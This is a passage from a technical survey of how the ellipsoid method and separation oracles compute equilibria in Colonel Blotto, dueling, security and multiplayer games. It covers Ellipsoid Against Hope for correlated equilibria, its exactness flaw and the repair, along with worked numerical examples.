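Suppose that in the game with three battlefields, the center of the ellipsoid proposes sending all three troops to one battlefield chosen at random, with U = 0. The commander then expects 1/3 on a battlefield where the opponent sends nobody, −1/3 where the opponent sends one or two troops, and −2/3 where the opponent sends three. The algorithm fills in a table of d(i, t):

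| | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **After battlefield 1** | 1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −2/3 |
| **After battlefield 2** | 2/3 | 0 | −2/3 | −2/3 |

On the last battlefield, the opponent does best by sending one troop, for a total of −2/3 − 1/3 = −1. Tracing the choices back gives the allocation (1, 1, 1). Since −1 is less than U = 0, the constraint for this allocation is violated and becomes the next cut. It requires the sum of x(i, 2) + x(i, 3) − x(i, 0) over the three battlefields to be at least U. For 30 troops and 20 battlefields, filling the table takes about 10,000 additions and comparisons, instead of a search through 1.9 × 10¹³ constraints.

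The membership constraints take more work to check. If x is not achievable, some linear inequality holds for every pure strategy but fails for x. Finding its 621 coefficients is another linear program, with one constraint for each pure strategy. The ellipsoid method solves this program too, and the same dynamic program finds its violated constraints. Each membership test therefore requires a complete run of the ellipsoid method inside the main run. At the end, the decomposition theorem turns the optimal marginals into a lottery over at most 621 allocations.

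The theorem depends on the game being zero-sum. If the two commanders could value the outcomes independently, a game with two battlefields could reproduce any two-player game by using that game's payoff table on one battlefield and zero payoffs on the other. Finding a Nash equilibrium would then be PPAD-complete. The theorem's running time is polynomial in the number of troops, not in the number of digits needed to write that number.

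Ahmadinejad and colleagues prove that the running time is polynomial but do not work out the exponent. For the ellipsoid method in general, *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (2025) gives a bound of order d³φ oracle calls, where d is the number of variables and φ measures the number of bits in a constraint. Each call also requires about d² operations on high-precision numbers. With 621 variables, d³ is about 240 million, and the bounds for the nested runs multiply. The theorem therefore does not show whether a game of this size can be solved in practice. *Fast and Simple Solutions of Blotto Games* (Behnezhad, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) later replaced the linear program with a compact one.

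### Duels and multilinear games

The proof for Blotto uses only two properties of the game. The payoff is linear in each player's marginals, and a polynomial-time algorithm can optimize any linear function over each player's pure strategies. Ahmadinejad and colleagues call zero-sum games with both properties polynomially separable and prove that all of them have polynomial-time equilibrium algorithms. Their other examples are mostly dueling games, which Nicole Immorlica and colleagues introduced in 2011. In a duel, two players solve the same optimization problem, and the winner is whoever has the better solution for a case drawn at random:

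- **Ranking duel:** Two search engines put the same web pages in order, and the one that lists a randomly chosen page higher wins. The marginals are the probabilities that each page stands at each position. With 20 pages there are 400 marginals and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings. A best response is a maximum-weight matching of pages to positions.
- **Search tree duel:** Each player arranges the same items in a binary search tree, and the one with the shorter path to a random item wins. The marginals are the probabilities of each item's depth. A dynamic program over subtrees finds a best response.
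- **Matching duel:** Each player pairs up the nodes of a graph with weighted edges, and the one who gives a random node the heavier edge wins. The marginals are the probabilities of using each edge. A best response is a maximum-weight perfect matching.

Immorlica and colleagues had solved the first two games with compact linear programs. Their method cannot solve the matching duel, because no polynomial-size linear program describes the polytope of perfect matchings, as Thomas Rothvoß proved in 2014. The ellipsoid method can still solve this game in polynomial time.

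*Multilinear Games*, by Chan, Jiang and colleagues, extends the marginal representation to more than two players. A game is multilinear if each player's payoff is linear in any one player's strategy when the others' strategies stay fixed. Congestion games, in which players choose routes through a network, are one example. Marginals again determine the payoffs, and a player with m marginals needs to mix at most m + 1 pure strategies. The payoffs are no longer zero-sum, so even an approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete to compute. However, the ellipsoid method finds an exact coarse correlated equilibrium if there are polynomial-time algorithms for best responses and for the rate at which payoffs change with each marginal. This is a weaker form of correlated equilibrium, in which players decide whether to follow the mediator before they hear their recommendations.

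### Goals that marginals cannot express

Marginals are enough only if each player cares about an expected total. *From Battlefields to Elections*, by Behnezhad, Blum and colleagues, uses the example of the US presidential election, where states are battlefields and a candidate needs 270 of 538 electoral votes. A strategy that wins 270 or 290 votes with equal probability always wins the election, while one that wins 260 votes with probability 9/10 and 460 with probability 1/10 usually loses, even though both average 280 votes. Whether a candidate reaches 270 depends on how results in different states combine, which the marginals do not determine.

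In the same work, they study a commander who wants to be certain of a payoff u. Randomizing does not help with this, so the commander needs a single allocation that guarantees u. The opponent's best response to a fixed allocation is a knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of battlefields that the available troops can capture. This problem is solvable in polynomial time when the troops are whole numbers, but that does not give a polynomial-time algorithm for the commander, who still has exponentially many allocations to choose from.

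If troops are divisible, the allocations that guarantee the commander a payoff of at least u form a convex set. The commander must place more troops than the opponent's whole army on every set of battlefields whose loss would leave a payoff below u. This gives a linear program with one variable per battlefield and exponentially many constraints, which the ellipsoid method solves in polynomial time.

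If the payoff may be any function of the two complete allocations, no method of this kind can work in general. *Optimal Strategies of Blotto Games* (Behnezhad, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2019) proves that finding an optimal strategy is then complete for exponential time, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists, whether or not P = NP.

### Security games

In a security game, a defender protects n targets with limited resources and an attacker chooses one target to attack. A pure strategy for the defender is a set of targets that the resources can cover at once. The collection E of these sets encodes practical constraints, such as which guard can reach which site. If the attacker hits target i, the defender gets r(i) if it is covered and a smaller amount c(i) if it is not. The attacker gets more if the target is uncovered. Coverage of the other targets doesn't affect either player's payoff.

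The marginals are the n probabilities x(i) that each target is covered. If the attacker attacks target i, the defender's expected payoff is x(i) · r(i) + (1 − x(i)) · c(i), regardless of how the other targets are covered. The attacker has n pure strategies, so there are only n payoff constraints. The only difficulty is describing which marginals the sets in E can achieve.

Given nonnegative weights w(i), the defender's best-response problem is to find the set in E with the largest total weight. If the attacker chooses target i with probability y(i), covering that target is worth w(i) = y(i) · (r(i) − c(i)). If there are ten identical guards and each can protect any target, the defender covers the ten targets with the largest weights.

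Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, proves that this problem determines how hard it is to solve the game. For any family of collections E, the following statements are either all true or all false:

- A polynomial-time algorithm solves the defender's best-response problem for all nonnegative weights.
- A polynomial-time algorithm finds an equilibrium of every zero-sum security game over E.
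- A polynomial-time algorithm finds a Stackelberg equilibrium of every security game over E.

Polynomial here means polynomial in the number of targets n, not in the number of sets in E. A fourth equivalent problem is finding the Nash equilibrium that is best or worst for the defender. In general two-player games, finding a player's best or worst equilibrium is NP-hard, even when the input is a full payoff table.

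### From best responses to equilibria

For the zero-sum case, Xu starts from the attacker's linear program. If the attacker uses probabilities y and the defender covers nothing, the defender's expected payoff is the sum of c(i) · y(i). Covering a set adds the weights of its targets. The attacker therefore minimizes the sum of c(i) · y(i) plus a number g, where g must be at least the total weight of each set in E. The program has n + 1 variables and one constraint for each set. The best-response oracle serves as its separation oracle, because all the constraints hold if the heaviest set weighs at most g.

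In a game with three sites and two guards, the defender loses 6, 3 or 2 if the attacker hits site 1, 2 or 3 while it is unguarded. Let y be the attack probabilities, let each site's weight be its probability times its loss, and let g be an upper bound on the total weight of any two sites. If the ellipsoid method tests y = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and g = 2.5, the weights are 2, 1 and 2/3. The heaviest pair has total weight 3, which exceeds 2.5, so the method adds the cut 6y(1) + 3y(2) ≤ g. The optimum is y = (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) with g = 2, where all three weights are 1 and the defender loses 3 − 2 = 1 on average.

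The defender's strategy comes from solving the dual program with only the pure strategies that produced the cuts. In the example, the defender leaves the three sites unguarded with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The defender then loses 1 on average, whichever site is attacked.

For Stackelberg equilibria, Xu fixes the attacker's response in advance and solves one linear program for each target k that the attacker might prefer. The same oracle separates over each dual program, a step that Xu leaves to the reader. The weight on target k can be negative, because covering k too well would send the attacker elsewhere, but the oracle accepts only nonnegative weights. If the defender may always leave a target uncovered, the algorithm can set the negative weight to zero, find the heaviest set and remove k from it.

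### From equilibria to best responses

Conversely, solving zero-sum security games requires being able to solve the best-response problem, even though a game requires finding only one strategy and the oracle must handle every choice of weights. Xu shows that an algorithm for the games can test whether given marginals are achievable. By the equivalence theorems of the last section, such a test leads to an algorithm for the best-response problem.

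To test a point x, Xu constructs a game in which coverage x gives the defender an expected payoff of 1 at every target. If x(i) is positive, the defender gets 1/x(i) when target i is covered and 0 when it is uncovered. If x(i) is zero, the defender gets 2 when the target is covered and 1 when it is uncovered. The value of this game is at least 1 exactly when some achievable marginals are at least as large as x at every target. With two guards and three targets, the point (0.9, 0.8, 0.5) gives a game with value 10/11, which is below 1, so the guards cannot achieve it. The point (5/6, 2/3, 1/2) gives a game with value 1.

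This test also accepts points that lie below achievable ones, which is harmless because lowering coverage never raises a total with nonnegative weights. A tiny bonus for every covered target ensures the final answer is a set the defender can deploy.

The equivalence holds for the class of games with all possible payoffs over E, not for each game separately. For example, Xu describes a game in which the targets are the links of a network where every two nodes are connected. A guard at a node covers all of its links, and every target has the same value. By symmetry, placing the guards uniformly at random is optimal and takes almost no computation, even though the best-response problem for arbitrary weights on these links is NP-hard. An NP-hardness result for a class of security games therefore does not imply that the game for a particular airport or port is hard to solve.

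### Easy and hard resource structures

If each guard can reach only certain targets, a pure strategy is a matching of guards to targets. Maximum-weight matching takes polynomial time, so by Xu's theorem finding an equilibrium does too. Patrols that move through space and time, such as boats escorting ferries, are also tractable when choosing their routes is a network flow problem.

Dmytro Korzhyk, Vincent Conitzer and Ronald Parr showed in 2010 that a game with identical resources can be solved in polynomial time if each resource covers a set of at most two targets, such as an air marshal's outbound and return flights. The problem becomes NP-hard when sets can contain three targets. Xu derives both results from the best-response problem alone, which is a covering problem that can be solved in polynomial time for pairs but is NP-hard for triples.

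Xu also used the theorem to show that equilibria are hard to find in a type of patrol game, which settled a question left open in 2014. Researchers had already shown that the game's best-response problem was NP-hard. Xu listed approximation as an open direction. Researchers knew that an efficient scheme for approximate best responses gives approximate zero-sum equilibria, but nobody had shown the converse.

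NP-hardness and polynomial time both describe the worst case, so neither predicts how long a solver will take on instances of practical size. Xu notes that an implementation can replace the ellipsoid method with column generation, which uses the same oracle. An oracle designed for one of these theorems can therefore serve as the main component of a practical solver, without guaranteeing its speed.

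### Recent uses of the method

*Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (2025) uses the ellipsoid method to show that the equilibrium of a game in which agents divide contributions among alternatives can be computed in polynomial time. The convex set in the proof has only polynomially many constraints, so the oracle can check them all. The proof uses the method, together with a 2007 theorem of Kamal Jain, to get an exact solution with a short description, rather than to handle exponentially many constraints.

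*Flow Games with Public Arcs* (2026) follows the original method more closely. In a flow game, a coalition of players earns the amount of flow that its part of a network can carry, and the problem is to divide the total earnings fairly. Each coalition gives one constraint, so n players give about 2ⁿ constraints. The separation problem is to find the coalition with the worst deal. An algorithm for this problem leads to a polynomial-time method for computing the nucleolus, the division that treats the worst-off coalitions as well as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. The proof solves at most one linear program of this kind per player.

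Other papers have weakened the oracle. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games* (Farina and Pipis, 2024) studies zero-sum games in which one player has exponentially many strategies. Its version of the method needs only a response that reaches a set payoff, not the best response. Such a response can be easy to find even where finding the best one is NP-hard. This version may also help with games that have no small set of marginals. *Polynomial-time computation of ℓ_p-contraction fixed points for even p* (2026) applies the idea outside game theory, to finding the point that a distance-shrinking map leaves in place. *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) applies it to games with continuous strategy sets.

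*In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026), which deals with another problem of sharing value among coalitions, uses the same separation oracles with both the ellipsoid method and constraint generation. The ellipsoid method is guaranteed to run in polynomial time but is inefficient in practice, while constraint generation is popular in practice but has no such guarantee.

For Blotto with divisible troops, where a commander can send any fraction of the army to a battlefield, the newest algorithm does not use the ellipsoid method. A marginal in this version is a distribution over infinitely many amounts, and rounding the amounts to a grid does not solve the problem. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games* (Bichler and Ghosh, 2026) gives a game with two battlefields where, on arbitrarily fine grids, a player can gain 1/12 of the total value by switching from an exact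 equilibrium of the rounded game to an amount between grid points. The player gains because slightly exceeding an amount that the opponent often chooses turns ties into wins.

Their algorithm selects a finite set of allocations for each player that avoids this problem, and finds an ε-equilibrium without listing the sets. It again uses a dynamic program to find good allocations, but combines it with multiplicative weights, an iterative method that shifts probability toward allocations that have done well. For a fixed ε, the running time is nearly linear in the length of the input. As ε shrinks, their bound on the number of bit operations grows at least as fast as 1/ε⁶, whereas the ellipsoid method's bound grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

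## Theorems for correlated equilibria in games with many players

Blotto and security games lead to huge linear programs because a single player has a huge number of strategies. In the thirty-driver game, each driver has only two strategies, but the program for a correlated equilibrium still has more than a billion variables, one for each combination of choices. Marginals cannot replace these variables because they omit the correlation between drivers' choices, which the mediator controls. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's method, Ellipsoid Against Hope, runs the ellipsoid method on a linear program already known to have no solution and builds a correlated equilibrium from the cuts.

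### The program and its infeasible dual

In the two-driver game of chicken, a, b, c and d were the probabilities of "both stop", "1 stops, 2 goes", "1 goes, 2 stops" and "both go". Ellipsoid Against Hope keeps the four obedience inequalities but drops the condition that the probabilities add up to one:

- maximize a + b + c + d
- subject to b − a ≥ 0, c − d ≥ 0, c − a ≥ 0 and b − d ≥ 0
- with a, b, c and d not negative.

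Setting all four numbers to zero always satisfies these inequalities. Multiplying any other solution by a positive number gives another solution, so the maximum is either zero or infinite. If it is infinite, dividing a nonzero solution by its total gives a correlated equilibrium. By linear programming duality, the maximum is infinite exactly when the dual program has no solution.

The dual has one variable for each obedience inequality. Let w₁ be driver 1's weight on switching from "stop" to "go" and z₁ the weight on switching from "go" to "stop", with w₂ and z₂ for driver 2. The dual asks for weights, none of them negative, that satisfy one inequality per outcome:

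- both stop: −w₁ − w₂ ≤ −1
- 1 stops, 2 goes: w₁ + z₂ ≤ −1
- 1 goes, 2 stops: z₁ + w₂ ≤ −1
- both go: −z₁ − z₂ ≤ −1.

Each left side is the sum of the drivers' losses from switching away from that outcome, each multiplied by its switching weight. When both stop, each driver would gain 1 by going, which counts as a loss of −1. A dual solution would therefore be a set of switching weights that makes the drivers' total weighted gain at least 1 at every outcome. Chicken has no such weights, because neither driver gains by switching when one stops and the other goes. In many games, every outcome has some player who would gain by switching, and then no single inequality is enough to show that the dual is infeasible.

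The thirty-driver dual has only 60 variables, so all the ellipsoid method needs is a separation oracle.

### The Hart–Schmeidler distribution

Sergiu Hart and David Schmeidler proved in 1989, without Nash's theorem, that every game has a correlated equilibrium. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden turned a version of this proof into the oracle. Given any nonnegative switching weights, the oracle constructs a probability distribution over outcomes under which the left sides of the dual inequalities average to zero. A dual solution would give an average of −1 or less, so the given weights are not a solution.

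The construction scales each player's weights down to probabilities and treats them as a Markov chain, a process that jumps at random from one strategy to another with fixed probabilities. A steady state of the chain is a distribution over strategies that the jumps leave unchanged. In the steady state, the flow from "stop" to "go" equals the flow back, so driver 1 stops with probability 3/4 if w₁ = 1 and z₁ = 3. Driver 2 stops with probability 1/4 if w₂ = 3 and z₂ = 1.

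If the two drivers draw their actions independently, the four outcomes have probabilities 3/16, 9/16, 1/16 and 3/16. The left sides of their inequalities are −4, 2, 6 and −4, so the weighted average is (−12 + 18 + 6 − 12)/16 = 0.

This cancellation happens in every game. If driver 1 draws an action and then switches according to the chain, the final action has the same probabilities as the original draw, because the chain is in its steady state. Driver 2's action is independent of driver 1's, so driver 1 faces the same probabilities of driver 2's actions after switching. The expected payoff therefore stays the same, and the gains and losses from switching add up to zero. The argument needs independence, because with correlated draws a switch would also change which of driver 2's actions driver 1 tends to face. The argument does not depend on the payoffs, so the same weights lead to the same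 distribution in every game with the same numbers of strategies.

The average of the left sides is itself a linear expression in the weights, and every dual solution would have to keep it at or below −1. In the example this condition, multiplied by 8, is

3w₁ − z₁ − w₂ + 3z₂ ≤ −8.

The left side is 0 at the given weights, so the inequality is a valid cut.

### An equilibrium from the cuts

The ellipsoid method now runs on the dual, and the oracle supplies a cut for every center. The method ends by establishing that the dual is infeasible, which was known from the start. The useful output is the list of cuts. If the small linear program containing only these cuts is infeasible, its dual is unbounded, and any nonzero solution of that dual gives the weights for mixing the product distributions that generated the cuts.

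Suppose another center is the mirror image of the one above, with w₁ = 3, z₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 and z₂ = 3. The oracle returns the cut −w₁ + 3z₁ + 3w₂ − z₂ ≤ −8. Adding it to the earlier cut gives 2(w₁ + z₁ + w₂ + z₂) ≤ −16, which is impossible because no weight is negative. Both cuts enter this sum equally, so the final program can give each product distribution a probability of 1/2.

The mixture has a = d = 3/16 and b = c = 5/16. It satisfies all four obedience inequalities, although neither product distribution does so alone. The mediator implements it by tossing a coin to choose a cautious driver. That driver hears "stop" with probability 3/4, and the other independently hears "stop" with probability 1/4. Each driver's expected payoff is 2.625, which is more than the 2.5 of the Nash equilibrium in which both randomize but less than the best possible 10/3.

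Writing down a correlated equilibrium for thirty drivers could take a billion numbers. Solving the final program gives one as a mixture of polynomially many product distributions, each described by thirty numbers. The mediator draws one of these distributions and then draws each driver's recommendation from it independently.

### Two assumptions about the game

Each coefficient in a cut is a sum over exponentially many outcomes, too many to add up term by term in a large game. But the coefficient for a player's switch from strategy i to strategy j equals the probability that the player chooses i, times the expected payoff of i minus that of j when everyone else draws independently. In the first cut above, driver 1 stops with probability 3/4. Against a driver 2 who stops a quarter of the time, stopping has an expected payoff of 1.75 and going has one of 1.25. The coefficient of w₁ is 3/4 ×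 0.5 = 3/8, which becomes 3 after multiplying by 8.

The theorem of Papadimitriou and Roughgarden accordingly requires two properties:

- **Polynomial type:** the number of players and the number of strategies per player are polynomial in the length of the game's description.
- **Polynomial expectation:** a polynomial-time algorithm computes any player's expected payoff when all players randomize independently.

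Most well-known succinct games with few strategies per player have the second property. In a polymatrix game, the expected payoff is a sum over two-player games. In a graphical game, a player's payoff depends only on the neighbors in a network, so the expected payoff is a sum over the neighbors' combinations of choices. Congestion games need a small dynamic program. Suppose a road takes 10, 20 or 40 minutes with one, two or three drivers on it, and two other drivers use it independently with probabilities 1/2 and 1/3. A driver on this road meets neither, one or both of them with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, so the expected trip is 20 minutes. With 29 other drivers, the program adds one driver at a time and updates the distribution of the number on the road, which takes a few hundred steps instead of a sum over 2²⁹ combinations.

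For most of these classes, this was the first polynomial-time algorithm for any kind of equilibrium without severe extra restrictions. Blotto games and game trees lack polynomial type, and Papadimitriou and Roughgarden thought in 2008 that such games would need radically different methods.

### A flaw in the exact version

When the ellipsoid method stops, it has shown only that the cuts' common solutions inside the starting ball fill very little volume. This proves that the cuts have no common solution only if the starting ball and the final volume suit the size of the numbers in the constraints. The dual's coefficients are differences between payoffs, while the cuts' coefficients are averages of these differences, weighted by probabilities. With thirty players, each of these probabilities is a product of thirty fractions.

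To address this difficulty, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden rounded the probabilities to multiples of a small number δ and ran the method for longer. In *Exchangeable equilibria contradict exactness of the Papadimitriou-Roughgarden algorithm* (2014, first posted in 2010), Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar showed that this does not work. The proof that rounding is harmless in a ball of radius R requires δ to be smaller than 1/R. With n players, however, the rounded cuts have denominators as large as δ⁻ⁿ, which require a ball of radius at least δ⁻ⁿ. A larger ball requires finer rounding, which requires a still larger ball.

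They also constructed a small game on which the method fails however long it runs. Three players each choose 0 or 1, and each receives the sum of the three choices, or 0 if all three choose 1. An equilibrium is easy to find. When two players choose 1 and one chooses 0, each gets 2 and nobody gains by switching. The ellipsoid method misses this equilibrium because it treats the players identically. If the starting ball is symmetric between the players, so is its center, and the oracle can then return a distribution in which all three randomize independently with the same odds. The resulting cut is symmetric, so the next ellipsoid is too. The final mixture therefore combines only distributions of this kind.

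Exactly one correlated equilibrium of this game has that form. Let q, r, s and t be the probabilities of any single outcome in which zero, one, two or three players choose 1. Obedience requires 2s − 2r ≥ q and r ≥ 2t − 2s. Every mixture of the symmetric kind also satisfies qs ≥ r² and rt ≥ s². Multiplying 2s − 2r ≥ q by s gives 2s² − 2rs ≥ qs ≥ r². Multiplying r ≥ 2t − 2s by r gives r² ≥ 2rt − 2rs ≥ 2s² − 2rs. Both can hold only if r² = 2s² − 2rs, so r/s = √3 − 1. The players must therefore choose 0 independently with probability 1 − 1/√3, or about 0.423. This probability is irrational, so a computer that works with fractions cannot output it.

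Each cut comes from some rational probability p of choosing 0. Stein and colleagues showed that any finite list of such cuts still has common solutions, with very large switching weights. If θ is the sum of each player's two weights, a cut from p = 1/2 leaves solutions with θ of about 17. A cut from p = 0.42, which is much closer to the irrational value, raises this to about 13,700. Because solutions to the cuts always remain, the final program has no nonzero solution.

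The method can still compute approximate equilibria despite this problem. Stein and colleagues added upper limits of 1/ε on the dual variables. The starting ball then depends on ε instead of the cuts, which removes the circular dependence between the ball and the rounding. The modified method finds an ε-correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the length of the game's description and log(1/ε). They doubted that any algorithm of this type could be exact.

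### Cuts from pure strategies

Jiang and Leyton-Brown, in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*, found an exact algorithm of this type. They report that Papadimitriou and Roughgarden acknowledged the flaw in a 2010 addendum. They also report that Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar later withdrew their paper from the preprint server, but they still believe its results are correct. The irrational equilibrium can also be checked by hand, as above, and the repair does not depend on who was right about the rounding.

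Their oracle starts from the Hart–Schmeidler distribution but returns a cut for a single outcome. The left sides of the dual inequalities average to zero under this distribution, so at least one of them is zero or more, and that inequality is violated. To find such an inequality among exponentially many, the oracle fixes one player's strategy at a time, choosing a strategy that keeps the average over the remaining random choices at zero or above. One always exists, because the current average is itself an average over that player's strategies. Computing these averages requires only the expected payoffs that the polynomial expectation property provides.

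In the three-player game, suppose every switching weight is 1, so each player chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability. The left sides for outcomes with zero, one, two and three players choosing 1 are −3, −1, 4 and −6.

1. If player 1 chooses 0, the average over the others is −1/4. If player 1 chooses 1, it is +1/4, so the oracle settles on 1.
2. If player 2 then chooses 0, the average is 3/2, so the oracle settles on 0.
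3. If player 3 chooses 0, the left side is −1. If player 3 chooses 1, it is 4, so the oracle settles on 1.

In the resulting outcome, players 1 and 3 choose 1 and player 2 chooses 0. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, and its inequality has no solution with nonnegative weights, so one cut is enough here. The oracle avoids the irrational equilibrium because going through the players in order breaks the symmetry between them.

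Every cut is now one of the dual's own inequalities, so its coefficients are no larger than the dual's. The starting ball and final volume that work for the dual therefore also work for the collected cuts, which avoids the circularity. However, a set of solutions can be flat and have no volume, so a small final volume does not rule out a solution. Jiang and Leyton-Brown therefore replace −1 on the right side with a slightly lower number. If some weights satisfied these stricter inequalities, a small cube of nearby weights would satisfy the original ones, and this cube would be too large to fit in the final ellipsoid. The stricter program therefore has no solution, and its dual yields an exact equilibrium with rational probabilities.

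This equilibrium is also simpler than a mixture of product distributions. It gives positive probability to at most 1 + n·m(m − 1) outcomes when n players have m strategies each. For thirty drivers that is at most 61 outcomes out of more than a billion. Anyone can verify the equilibrium by looking up the payoffs of these outcomes and their one-player deviations. The cuts are also deeper, so the method needs fewer iterations, but each iteration takes more work, and the proven bound still grows with the sixth power of the number of dual variables.

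The same fix applies to a procedure that Hart and Yishay Mansour published in 2010 for players who know only their own payoffs. Because the Hart–Schmeidler distribution does not depend on payoffs, a coordinator can compute it alone and send it to everyone. Each player replies with the coefficients that involve their own payoffs, and the coordinator combines them into the cut. With the pure-strategy oracle, the players reach an exact correlated equilibrium after exchanging polynomially many bits.

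### Why the best equilibrium is harder to find

Ellipsoid Against Hope finds a correlated equilibrium, but it may be a poor one. For most linear programs, finding the best solution is about as hard as finding any solution. Here, finding the best one is harder, because the method relies on knowing in advance that an equilibrium exists, and nobody knows in advance whether there is one with a total payoff of, say, 100.

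The difference is visible in the dual. To maximize the drivers' total payoff in chicken, the dual minimizes a number v under these inequalities:

- both stop: −w₁ − w₂ + 8 ≤ v
- 1 stops, 2 goes: w₁ + z₂ + 6 ≤ v
- 1 goes, 2 stops: z₁ + w₂ + 6 ≤ v
- both go: −z₁ − z₂ ≤ v.

The minimum is v = 20/3, with w₁ = w₂ = 2/3 and z₁ = z₂ = 0, which matches the 10/3 each driver gets in the best equilibrium. A separation oracle for this dual must decide whether given weights and v satisfy every inequality. The Hart–Schmeidler distribution makes the weighted terms average to zero, but the total payoff remains, and its average may lie below v even if some outcome violates its inequality. When all the weights are zero, the oracle must decide whether any outcome has a total payoff above v, which is already NP-hard for many succinct games.

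Papadimitriou and Roughgarden prove that finding the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff is hard. For graphical games, they start from a logical formula made of clauses such as "A or not B or C". Each variable becomes a player who chooses true or false and always receives 0. Each clause becomes a player who names one of its three variables and receives 1 if that variable's value makes the clause true. If an assignment satisfies the whole formula, every clause player receives 1 in some outcome. No player could receive more, so this outcome is a correlated equilibrium. If no assignment satisfies the formula, every distribution over outcomes has a lower expected total payoff. An algorithm for the best correlated equilibrium would decide whether the formula can be satisfied, which is NP-hard. Finding some equilibrium of this game is easy, because every variable player can choose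 true and each clause player can name a variable that makes its clause true, if there is one.

The same holds for congestion games, scheduling games and several others, and Bernhard von Stengel proved it for polymatrix games. It does not hold for graphical games whose networks are close to trees, or for anonymous games, in which payoffs depend on how many others choose each action but may differ from player to player.

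Anonymous games even have a compact linear program. For thirty drivers, it has 1,800 variables, one for each combination of a driver, that driver's choice and the number of other drivers who go. Without further constraints, these variables can be inconsistent. With two drivers, for example, driver 1's variables could mean that driver 1 certainly goes and driver 2 stops, while driver 2's variables mean the opposite. Adding 31 variables for the total number of drivers who go, and equations linking them to the 1,800, rules this out. Any linear programming algorithm can then find the best equilibrium, so the ellipsoid method is no longer necessary.

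### Game trees and Φ-equilibria

The card-game player from the first section has 2²⁶ pure strategies, or complete plans. A correlated equilibrium over plans must satisfy an obedience inequality for each ordered pair of them, about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ in all. The dual then has exponentially many variables as well as exponentially many inequalities, so Ellipsoid Against Hope no longer runs in polynomial time.

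Von Stengel and Françoise Forges proposed a way around this in 2008, the extensive-form correlated equilibrium. The mediator still draws complete plans but reveals each recommended move only when the player reaches the information set where it applies. The player therefore knows less at every step, and polynomially many linear inequalities suffice to describe obedience. Wan Huang and von Stengel published an adaptation of Ellipsoid Against Hope to these inequalities in the same year. Each cut comes from a product distribution in which the players randomize independently at every information set. Jiang and Leyton-Brown noted that the adaptation had the same precision flaw and repaired it in the same way, settling one information set at a time instead of one player at a time.

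A more general definition covers this equilibrium and many others. Let Φ be a set of functions, each of which turns any strategy of a player into another strategy. A Φ-equilibrium is a distribution over joint strategies from which no player gains by applying a function in Φ to the recommended strategy. Some choices of Φ give familiar concepts:

- If Φ contains only constant functions, which replace every recommendation by the same strategy, the result is the coarse correlated equilibrium.
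- If Φ contains all linear functions of the realization weights, the result is the linear-deviation correlated equilibrium. It is stricter than the extensive-form correlated equilibrium.
- If Φ contains all functions, the result is the ordinary correlated equilibrium over complete plans, often called the normal-form correlated equilibrium.

A linear function in the card game is a 52 × 52 table, which has far fewer entries than there are pairs of plans. Farina and Pipis used this compact form to give the first polynomial-time algorithm for exact linear-deviation correlated equilibria in game trees. They describe the search for an equilibrium as a zero-sum game between a mediator, who picks a distribution over outcomes, and a deviator, who picks a function for each player. The deviator's payoff is the players' total gain from deviating. The value of this game is zero, since an equilibrium exists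 and the deviator can always choose to change nothing.

The usual method for such a game would call an oracle for the mediator's best response, which is NP-hard to compute. One can show this by adding an option to decline to play at the start of a game, where a refusal by either player gives both of them 0. If the deviator always makes both players decline, the mediator's best response is the outcome with the highest total payoff, which is NP-hard to find in a game tree.

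The method therefore uses a good-enough-response oracle, which returns any response that gives the mediator at least the value of the game, here zero. One such response is a fixed point, a mixed strategy for each player that the deviator's function leaves unchanged, so the deviator gains nothing. The steady state of a Markov chain is a fixed point, so the Hart–Schmeidler distribution is a special case. When the function is linear, a linear program finds the fixed point.

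The last step is to turn the fixed point into pure strategies, as in the repaired algorithm. Trying all of a player's pure strategies would take too long. But by the decomposition theorem of Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver, each player's fixed point can be written as a mixture of a few pure strategies, so the oracle has to try only these.

### Nested runs for nonlinear deviations

Fixed points of nonlinear functions are hard to compute. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2025), in *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability*, replace them with expected fixed points. An expected fixed point of a function φ is a distribution over strategies x under which the average of φ(x) equals the average of x. For example, the function on the numbers from 0 to 1 that sends everything below 1/2 to 1 and everything else to 0 has no fixed point. But if x is 0 or 1 with equal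 probability, so is φ(x), and both averages are 1/2. Because payoffs are linear in each player's own strategy, equal averages make the expected gain from deviating zero.

An easy way to approximate an expected fixed point is to apply φ repeatedly from any starting point and take the uniform distribution over the points visited. The average change per step is the distance between the starting point and the final point divided by the number of steps, so reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε steps. This is too slow for an algorithm whose running time should grow only with log(1/ε).

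Zhang and colleagues therefore compute the expected fixed point with Ellipsoid Against Hope as well. The opponent in this smaller problem chooses a direction y and aims for φ to move the average strategy backwards along it. A good-enough response is the strategy that already lies furthest back along y, because φ must return a valid strategy and so cannot move it any further back. Each step of the outer ellipsoid method, which searches over deviations, runs this inner computation for every player.

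Nonlinear functions cause another difficulty, because a center of the outer ellipsoid may describe a function that sends some strategies outside the strategy set, and checking for this directly is intractable. The inner run makes a full check unnecessary, since it finds either an approximate expected fixed point or a strategy that the function sends outside, which gives a cut.

The result is an algorithm that computes ε-approximate Φ-equilibria in games where payoffs are linear in each player's own strategy. Its running time is polynomial in the number of players, in log(1/ε) and in k, the number of coefficients that describe a function in Φ. Polynomials of any fixed degree have polynomially many coefficients, so the algorithm is efficient for them. If Φ contains all functions from plans to strategies, k is exponential in the size of the tree, and the theorem gives no efficient algorithm.

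### Concave games and the open case

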